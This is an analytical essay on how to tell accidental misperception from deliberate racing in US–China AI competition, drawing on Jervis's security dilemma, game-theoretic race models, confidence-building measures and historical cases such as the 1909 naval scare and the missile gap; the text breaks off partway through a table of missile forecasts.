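# Distinguishing accidental misperception from deliberate racing in AI development

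## Misperception, deliberate racing and confidence-building measures

Governments and companies that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) watch one another for signs of a race. A rival that suddenly builds more data centres or funds more military projects may be trying to get ahead and stay there. It may also be acting out of fear, because its leaders wrongly believe that the other side is seeking dominance. The distinction matters because a policy that calms a frightened rival can encourage an ambitious one. Political scientists have studied this ambiguity since the early Cold War, mostly in relation to armaments, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

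### One build-up, three explanations

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. An official in Beijing could interpret what this spending means for China in at least three ways.

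The Americans may be spending because they wrongly believe that China is already racing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this narrative taking hold in the United States, and finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to be the first to reach artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, part of the American effort is a response to an imagined threat, although a secret Chinese programme could leave the same public record.

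The United States may instead be racing deliberately. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements that suggest this, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that the United States "has got to lead" in AI and Google's description of a "global AI competition". Such statements are weaker evidence of deliberate racing than they appear, because other motives could explain them. Amazon told a federal inquiry into AI policy that open markets and technological dynamism would best serve national security, but a large technology company would presumably want those things even without a foreign rival. Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 about "hostile foreign adversaries" could come from fear as easily as from ambition.

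The third explanation involves no race. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the same quarter, to $30.7 billion, and that demand for its data centres exceeded what it could supply. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found strong demand alongside the enormous spending. Companies can therefore have a commercial reason to build without a geopolitical one. Armed forces can adopt AI in a similarly routine way. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), judged military spending on AI to be modest and compared it to the decades-long adoption of computers and networks. That judgement predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current budgets, but this kind of routine adoption still exists. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance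 Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

The spending total would look roughly the same under all three explanations, so the official in Beijing can infer very little from it alone. Its likelihood ratio (how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another) is close to 1. More detailed evidence helps a little. Business Standard reports that the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a day after announcing their results, and that three of them had negative cash flow. If their boards kept building at this pace against investors' clear wishes, a purely commercial explanation would become harder to defend, although boards also misjudge future profits.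 The explanations can also all be partly true, since a company can build for its customers while a government encourages it out of fear or ambition.

### Misreading, racing and malfunction

A misperception is a mistaken belief about a rival's intentions or capabilities. The most important one for AI is the belief that a rival willing to hold back is seeking dominance. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) also included miscalculated consequences and wrong guesses about how others would respond to a policy. He separated mistakes about what a state wants from mistakes about the situation it faces, and observed that decision-makers surprised by a rival usually conclude that they misread its motives. For example, a Chinese laboratory might hurry to train a model before export controls cut off its supply of chips, and an American analyst who sees only the hurry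 may attribute it to ambition.

Deliberate racing means speeding up to get or stay ahead, with a correct view of what the rival wants. Jervis points out that wars can also start without misperception, and gives the example of Japan's attack on Russia in 1904. The Japanese army put its chances at fifty-fifty and the navy expected to lose half its forces, but the government judged the gamble worthwhile. One way to distinguish deliberate racing from misperception, at least in principle, is to ask whether a government would have reason to slow down if it learned the truth about its rival. It would if it had been acting on a misperception, whereas a deliberate racer would carry on.

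An AI malfunction is a different problem from an accidental misperception, which is an unintended misreading and can happen without any machine failing. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes malfunctions such as a drone straying into a neighbour's airspace or an air-defence system firing at an object that poses no threat. Better testing would reduce such failures even if governments understood each other perfectly. But a malfunction can cause a misperception, and racing makes malfunctions more likely. CNAS points out that a government whose forces come under fire from an autonomous system may not know whether the other side's leaders intended the attack, and that fear of falling behind can push armed forces to shorten their testing.

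### The security dilemma

Governments that want only their own safety can still end up competing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account. The security dilemma exists because many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. No higher authority can enforce states' promises, and a peaceful government cannot bind its successors. Each state therefore prepares for the worst, and its preparations look threatening to others. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid a rival's coast, cut off its trade or isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended.

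Jervis traced the worst effects to leaders' failure to see that their own arms alarm others, and therefore that others may be arming out of fear. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take any objection to its weapons as proof of aggression. His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would have counted as evidence of aggression even if it came from fear.

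New technology makes this worse, because rivals do not know how the other side will use it or how powerful it will become. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argued that AI creates both kinds of doubt. Armed forces are building it into tanks, submarines and command centres, and nobody can reliably forecast its long-term progress. The possibility that a rival will find a surprising use for it is enough to make military planners suspicious.

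Writers disagree about how much misperception the security dilemma needs. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of spiralling competition. States with compatible goals can arm against each other because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions, even if no one reasons badly. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception fuels and call the others security dilemmas. The distinction matters because better information can correct a misperception but cannot remove uncertainty about what a rival will want in ten years.

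### Two models with opposite remedies

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two accounts of how conflicts grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarise both.

In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another and expects it to give way. The other state becomes frightened or angry, and more hostile. The first concludes that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Each government underestimates how aggressive its own conduct looks, believes circumstances left it no choice, and assumes the other side knows this. Two states with minor differences can come close to war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

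In the deterrence model, one state makes a concession and expects goodwill in return, but the other decides that its threats have worked and asks for more. When the first state finally refuses to concede more, the other no longer believes it and goes too far. The remedy in this model is firmness from the start.

Suppose Washington tightens its controls on the export of advanced chips to China. If Beijing has been building AI mainly out of fear, the controls confirm that fear and Beijing builds faster. If Beijing means to dominate, the controls slow it down and show that it will meet resistance. An American offer to hold back would reassure Beijing if it was afraid, but would give it a lead if it meant to dominate. Britain made the mistake of conciliating an ambitious rival in the 1930s. As Jervis describes it, the British had come to think of the First World War as a product of needless hostility,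 so they treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances. A good understanding of the security dilemma made that mistake more likely.

The MIT notes list conditions that favour firmness or conciliation. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state is probing to find out whether others have noticed. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors that sincerely see themselves as victims. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, and when they add to its power to take more. Advanced chips seem to be a concession of that kind, since the recipient can use them to gain further advantages.

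A rival might respond well to either policy, or badly to both. Jervis put Hitler in the second group, arguing that the appeasers misread him completely and that their critics failed to see that only a war could stop him. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) added what he called a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but cannot have it at the same time, for instance because each feels safe only with the larger army. Conciliating such a state would be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive. A government convinced that only a permanent lead in AI can protect it is in this position. It counts as a deliberate racer, even if it is frightened, because it understands its rival correctly and races anyway.

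Jervis doubted that outsiders could sort states into these groups by watching them, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. If conduct alone revealed the motive, governments would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. He advised scholars to look for the answer in the archives, but warned that they might not find an unambiguous one even there. Officials judging a current AI programme do not have access to such records.

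### What confidence-building measures are

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps such as hotlines, notifications, data exchanges and visits that make a state's intentions and activities easier for other states to understand. The United States and the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War so that any war would result from a decision rather than a misunderstanding. CNAS, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, sorts them into four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness or movement of forces. Puscas stresses that CBMs are voluntary, do not address the root causes of a conflict, and need not restrict a country's development of AI.

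That last feature separates them from arms control, in which states agree to forgo researching, building, fielding or using certain weapons. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party does what it has declared. These categories sometimes overlap. An inspection can serve as a CBM and also verify a treaty, and a code of conduct for military AI starts to resemble arms control once a government cuts its own programme because it believes others are following the code. CNAS warns that such a government would be vulnerable if the others cheated. Puscas lists selective implementation and deception among the known weaknesses of CBMs.

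Most proposals for confidence-building measures concern military AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, extends such measures to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that private companies build and sell. This makes sense if the worry is a race in AI generally, but it applies a tool that armed forces designed for use with one another to civilian companies.

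### Why AI is hard to read

Jervis thought that the security dilemma would nearly disappear if weapons for defence looked different from weapons for attack. Peaceful states could then recognise each other, and would have warning when another state began to prepare for war. He noted that governments already look for purchases that reveal a state's intentions. For example, a railway towards a border causes more alarm if it has no commercial value, because its only use would then be military.

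A data centre fails this test because it has obvious commercial value, so neither building one nor using it commercially shows whether the builder's intent is hostile. The chips that serve a bank's customers can also train a model to plan military operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary during the disarmament talks of the 1930s, argued that there are clear cases of offence and defence even though the line between them is blurred. Some AI also has a clear purpose, such as the targeting software in a combat drone, but the most capable general models, which worry rivals most, are among the unclear cases.

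Commercial development of AI adds to the difficulty. Meserole observed that armed forces used to develop most major military technologies themselves, whereas commercial firms drive AI through a global supply chain. A foreign observer has to guess at the motives of several companies and their government, and at how much the government controls those companies. Commercial development also has an advantage, because firms that sell products and report to shareholders disclose a good deal about what they can do. Meserole warned that separating the American and Chinese markets would remove this source of information and leave each side more uncertain about the other.

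An analyst can count missiles and estimate their range, but the visible quantities in AI are mostly inputs such as money, chips and electricity. Even these are hard to measure. Fitzgerald's total covers all the capital spending of the four American companies, while Business Standard describes a nearly identical sum, $207 billion, as AI-related. A model's abilities lie in software, which satellites cannot photograph. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that a false show of progress could lead other countries to pursue abilities that nobody has. CNAS thought the shift to software would probably make military strength harder to judge, but allowed for the opposite, since AI can also help intelligence agencies analyse what they collect.

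These difficulties leave three questions open. CBMs work by correcting false beliefs, so it is unclear what they can do when the racing is deliberate and the beliefs are true. It is also unclear how observers interpret a sudden gain in AI capability, and how quickly they come to treat it as a threat. The third question is whether, if outsiders can see so little of what an AI programme is for, a government might announce restraint, benefit when its rival relaxes, and keep preparing.

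## What formal models say better information can change

The value of confidence-building measures depends on what a government would do if its beliefs were correct. Game theorists study this by giving each possible outcome a number for how much a player likes it, then working out the player's best choice given what it expects the other player to do. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order distinguishes one game from another.

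### Three games behind the same race

Suppose two rival governments each decide whether to race in AI or hold back, and neither knows what the other will do. Both value mutual restraint most, at 4. A government that races alone gets a lead but also a more dangerous technology, which it values at 3. If both race, each gets 2. A government that holds back while the other races gets 0. These payoffs create a trust dilemma. A government that is certain its rival will hold back will do the same, because 4 is more than 3. If it is certain its rival will race, it will race too, because 2 is more than 0.

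Governments are rarely certain what a rival will do. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will therefore race, while one that puts it at 70 per cent will hold back, even if they want the same things. Reassurance can end this race by raising q above 2/3. The threshold is this high because a government loses 2 if it holds back against a racing rival, but only 1 if it races against a restrained one.

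If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a government does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival. Even proof that the rival is peaceful would give it no reason to hold back. But both sides would still gain from an enforceable agreement, since each would get 4 instead of 2. The penalties can be moderate. If sanctions lower the payoff of racing by 1.5, racing alone yields 3.5 and mutual racing yields 0.5. The game is then a trust dilemma again, and each side will hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

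In a deadlock, even an enforceable agreement fails. Suppose a government values mutual racing at 4 and mutual restraint at 2, perhaps because it expects to win. It has no reason to sign an agreement to hold back, except to deceive its rival or gain time. One such government is enough to cause a race, because a peaceful rival that understands its payoffs will not want to be the only one holding back.

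| Outcome for one side | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What could stop it racing | Confidence above 2/3 that the rival will hold back | An enforced agreement | A change in its payoffs |

Deliberate racing therefore covers two cases that need different remedies. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would accept limits if it could be sure that its rival would comply too, so negotiators should work on verification and penalties. A government in a deadlock will race until racing becomes less attractive, for instance because its rival denies it the chips needed to win or because it comes to fear the technology. A government in Jervis's "deep" security dilemma, which feels safe only with a permanent lead, also has deadlock payoffs.

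### Promises and costly signals

Likelihood ratios also show how far a piece of evidence should move an observer. Suppose analysts in Washington think Beijing is equally likely to be a security seeker, which would hold back if it felt safe, or a dominance seeker, which would not. They update these one-to-one odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. To reach odds of two to one, they need evidence that is twice as probable from a security seeker as from a dominance seeker. If they had started with a 20 per cent chance that Beijing was a security seeker, or odds of one to four, they would need a ratio of 8. A gesture that reassures a mildly suspicious rival can therefore fail to reassure a more suspicious one.

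Public promises usually have a ratio near 1. A dominance seeker would like its rival to relax and loses little by promising restraint, which is why game theorists call such statements cheap talk. If 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of dominance seekers would make the promise, hearing it raises the analysts' confidence from 50 to 51 per cent. Suppose instead that Beijing lets foreign engineers monitor its largest data centres, and that 60 per cent of security seekers would do this but only 10 per cent of dominance seekers. The ratio is 6, and confidence rises to 86 per cent. A refusal would lower confidence to 31 per cent, so the 40 per cent of security seekers that refuse, for reasons such as protecting military secrets, would look more dangerous than they are.

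An act of reassurance is informative only if a security seeker would do it and a dominance seeker would not, so a large sacrifice is not enough. Suppose that without reassurance both sides will race and each will get a payoff of 2. A security seeker with trust-dilemma payoffs gains another 2 if its rival comes to trust it, because the two can then move to mutual restraint. A dominance seeker with prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains another 3, because it can race alone. If each type would lose 1 by making a gesture, both will make it and the rival learns nothing. If each would lose 2.5, only the dominance seeker will make it. For a signal to be useful, the dominance seeker must lose more than 3 by sending it and the security seeker less than 2. Placing a stock of advanced chips under joint control might meet this condition, since a government that had planned to use those chips in a sprint would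 lose much more than one that had not.

Signaling good intentions is often risky because a rival may take advantage of the signal. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Scholars disagree about how often suitable signals exist. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, some argue that peaceful states can always find a gesture that gives up enough to be credible but not too much to risk. Offensive realists, who think the international system forces states to compete, reply that states have to assume the worst about each other anyway.

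*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models leaders whose statements cause businesses to make expensive changes in expectation of international cooperation. If those changes are expensive enough, a leader who means to cooperate can prove it by announcing it. For example, an American president who announced a limit on training frontier models might cause companies to cancel orders for chips and data centres, and a president who was bluffing would have to bear the damage. The same announcement would reveal little if investors did not believe it and carried on as before.

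Even if a government knows its rival is peaceful, it must also judge what that rival believes, because in a trust dilemma a peaceful rival will race if it doubts the other side. Suppose Washington is 80 per cent sure that Beijing is a security seeker, and 80 per cent sure that a security-seeking Beijing would trust Washington enough to hold back. The chance of Chinese restraint is then 64 per cent, just under the threshold of 2/3, so Washington races.

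In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models (*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, 2025), public misperceptions, which both sides know about, eventually lead to cooperation, whereas private ones can trap both sides in conflict. This is probably because a government that knows its rival has received a false alarm can make allowances for a hostile reply. If only the rival saw the alarm, its reply looks like unprovoked aggression. The result favours channels through which governments can tell each other what alarmed them as well as what they intend.

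### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. It builds on older research on arms races, citing *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson among the works that showed how countries can end up in bad outcomes that neither can escape by acting alone.

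In the RAND model, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country gets there first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. When either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added danger of war, misuse or loss of control over the system.

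A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than the shared cost, c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game, which here means the same thing. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 20. With a shared cost of 15, each country will accelerate whatever the other does, but with a shared cost of 30, a country will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

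The minimum confidence each country needs in the other is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost, which here is 20/30, or 2/3 again. If the cost were 21, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each country would need to be 95 per cent sure of the other. At a cost of 100, 20 per cent would be enough. A negotiator therefore learns less from the name of the game than from how far it is from the line between a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, because a trust dilemma just past that line is almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

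Abraham and colleagues consider a deadlock implausible because, in their model, both countries would prefer mutual acceleration only if the danger were a benefit. This follows from their assumption that the countries are identical. Suppose instead that one country has more chips and expects to win 90 per cent of the time if both accelerate, but only half the time if both keep to the baseline pace. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 30, mutual acceleration is worth 62 to that country and mutual restraint 60, so it prefers mutual acceleration despite the danger and is in a deadlock. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs among the limitations of their model. This limitation matters a good deal because few would describe the United States and China as identical competitors in AI.

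They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and add the returns each earns from AI in the meantime. Restraint can then survive even where a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma, but only if steady development earns more in the meantime than racing does. With a shared cost of 15, a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and no punishment for defecting, steady development must earn about 0.6 more per round than racing. If the chance of arrival is 50 per cent, it must earn 5 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as governments come to think AGI is close.

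Two countries that interact repeatedly can also threaten to race permanently if the other stops cooperating. Abraham and colleagues point out that this works only if each can detect what the other is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, reliable information about a rival's actions can make the threat of punishment credible, even though learning what the rival wants does not change the best choice.

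Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about artificial superintelligence (ASI). They assume, as people who favour racing usually do, that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that saw such a system coming might attack to stop it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would rather not build ASI if they could trust the other not to, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

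They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. The printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. This looks like a mistake, because those numbers make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, which contradicts their definition of a trust dilemma. If the state that holds back alone gets 0 and the one that races alone gets 2, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be enough, as they argue.

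Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States is close to building ASI and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI instead. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, a government that cares only about survival will build. It would stop only if it put the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10 per cent, which means being more than 90 per cent confident of Chinese restraint. The example leaves out the risks of war and of concentrated power at home, which would lower the confidence required. But it shows that a real danger of catastrophe does not by itself make trust easy. It also shows that the threshold of one in nine depends on assuming that holding back alone is only slightly worse for a state than racing alongside its rival.

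### What drives the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of holding back. In the RAND model, someone always builds AGI, so a country has to worry about losing even if its rival goes slowly. Katzke and Futerman consider an agreement under which nobody builds ASI, so a country doesn't have to worry about losing to a rival that keeps the agreement.

Suppose that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and that a country values a world without ASI at zero. If its rival has stopped, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. Above 10 per cent, the game is a trust dilemma, and how bad losing would be matters only if the country doubts that its rival has really stopped. Suppose the chance of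 catastrophe is 20 per cent and the two would be evenly matched in a race. For stopping to be worthwhile, the country must be at least 44 per cent confident that its rival has stopped if losing is as bad as winning is good, and at least 80 per cent confident if losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Warnings about life under a rival's AI therefore do not turn this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but they greatly increase the reassurance that each side needs.

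The size of the winner's prize is also in doubt. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, questions whether the United States could gain a decisive advantage over China at all. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents, and its lead over China is much smaller. A race might instead end in something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, with both sides more dangerous and neither dominant. The comparison with those wars is imperfect, because an AI that could disable nuclear weapons would give a different kind of power. In the RAND model, if the gap between winning and losing falls from 80 to 40, the gain from accelerating falls from 20 to 10. With a shared cost of 30, a country then needs only a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back for holding back to be worthwhile.

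A smaller prize might also reduce the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that much of the danger comes from the prize itself, because a rival has most reason to attack an AI project that would leave it defenceless, and an uncontrolled system does most harm if it can overpower armies. In the basic RAND model, the prize (A) and the danger (c) are independent, a simplification that Abraham and colleagues say could change the results. If the two rise together, the prospect of total victory does not necessarily make racing more sensible. But a government that believes in the prize and doubts the danger will still race.

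This makes beliefs about the technology as important as beliefs about the rival. Suppose Beijing puts the shared cost at 30, Washington puts it at 10, and the gain from accelerating is 20. Washington then sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. Beijing sees a trust dilemma, but expects Washington to race and does the same. This can happen even if both governments understand each other's intentions perfectly. Washington is racing deliberately in the sense used here, yet it might stop if it learned how dangerous the technology was. Neither of the main models includes this case, because both assume that governments agree on the risk. Evidence of danger that both governments accept, and know the other accepts, could do more to stop this race than any assurance about intentions.

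Reassuring evidence could have the opposite effect. If new safety methods reduced the shared cost from 30 to 15, they would turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma and make racing the better choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models technology races between great powers, describes a similar effect. When competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt them to take more risks, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

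### When information makes a race more dangerous

Other models assume that rivals are already racing and predict how much safety they will give up to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds another team's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

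Surprisingly, knowing more makes the teams less safe. When two teams have maximum enmity and capability varies between 0 and 2, there is no disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, because both choose full safety. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the stronger team cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, which happens more often.

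Making every team's capability public can lower the risk when the rivals are less hostile. With enmity at half its maximum and capability varying only between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information in some situations and keeping it secret in others, but warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of their model.

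In that model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a parameter called decisiveness, which determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When both sides' capabilities are published, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up and the stronger one has little to fear, while rivals who discover that they are close cut corners to get ahead. In the paper's main example, which assumes high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives its owner about a 65 per cent chance of winning. The warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead greatly improves the chance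 of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate how decisiveness can rise as scientists learn how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. If AI follows the same course, capability disclosures that are harmless while the route to AGI is unclear could become dangerous once rivals agree on how to build it. This prediction is a guess from one case, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure.

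Emery-Xu and colleagues also use their model to explain the space race. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and gave their own programme low priority. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then made the American programme a priority, and it launched a satellite four months later. The example fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it to illustrate their argument, so it does not test the model. National pride would also explain the American response.

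Close races are not the most dangerous in every model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rivals that can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. If they are very hostile, the greatest danger comes from a capable competitor that is somewhat behind and gambles on an unsafe system, and the risk falls when it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, the one behind tends to wait. An American official deciding whether to reveal a lead would therefore need to know how hostile China was, but the official is uncertain about that.

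These results concern information about capabilities, but reassurance in a trust dilemma depends on information about what a rival will do. A hotline call explaining why a laboratory has suddenly bought more chips can calm a rival without revealing how good the laboratory's models are. An exchange of test results might instead make both countries hurry by revealing that they are almost level. But a government cannot prove that it is holding back without showing something about its programme. Research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare found that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this research, think a ban on ASI could meet this condition because an ASI project would currently need huge data centres that governments can observe from outside. They acknowledge that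 this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less compute.

Governments can also offer information in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Sharing discoveries could help in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance about intentions fails, because it makes holding back more worthwhile. But it may not work when the rewards of technological leadership are high, because whether the rivals can avoid a race then depends on how far ahead the leader is.

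## Past cases of misread build-ups and hidden ones

Jervis advised scholars to look in the archives to learn why states arm. Records and confessions that emerged later show what a rival was really doing in several past build-ups, so historians can compare that with what outsiders believed at the time. In some cases governments overestimated a rival, and in others a rival that had promised restraint was secretly preparing.

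### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 British ministers learned that Germany seemed to be building battleships ahead of its published timetable. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the latest type of heavy warship, by the spring of 1912. It now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, against 18 British ones. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. After a public outcry and a bitter cabinet dispute, it ordered eight in 1909. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

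David Lloyd George, then in charge of the Treasury, dismissed the evidence that Germany was building battleships ahead of schedule as "contractors' gossip", and many historians have agreed with him. Seligmann went through the Admiralty's papers for *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* and found that much of the information was accurate. In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that two battleship contracts not due until the following April had already gone to shipyards. Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms company Vickers who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, could not get into the Schichau yard in Danzig, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it. He saw workers laying a battleship's keel where the yard had just launched a small cruiser, apparently early to make room for the battleship. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval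 office, admitted that he had promised two contracts ahead of time.

The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Tirpitz said that he had wanted a better price, that one yard had started work to avoid dismissing its men, and that he still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date. Neither ship entered service early. The director of naval intelligence thought Germany could finish such ships in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. British reports had described the excellent shipyards and gun factories in detail but missed the slow delivery of armour plate, which a single combine controlled, and the delays that German naval officials caused by changing designs.

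The innocent explanation had probably reached London before the alarming one. Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, later claimed he told the Admiralty in August 1908 that German yards were starting ships early to keep men employed during a slump. Seligmann finds this credible because, ten days after meeting Dumas, Admiral Fisher, the navy's professional head, gave the same reason in a letter for a rumoured extra ship. By 1909 the Admiralty had stopped giving Germany the benefit of the doubt. Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships early, so his truthful statement about delivery dates convinced nobody. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". The mistake became clear only with time, after Britain had paid for its ships.

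An article in *The Economist* in June 1912, which a newspaper reprinted as *"Economist" Reminiscent*, treated the scare as one of the regular panics on which the arms trade depended. Commercial interest did play some part. The Admiralty distrusted one informant, H. H. Mulliner, because his company stood to gain from naval orders, but Dawson's company also stood to gain. But Tirpitz's admission confirmed the central facts, and the attaché had no commercial interest in the matter. Britain was also right that Germany was building a fleet to challenge it, though it misjudged how fast the challenge was growing.

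### The missile gap

The United States made a larger mistake of the same kind half a century later. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and soon afterwards it launched the first satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). The table compares American intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers the CIA later established.

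| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
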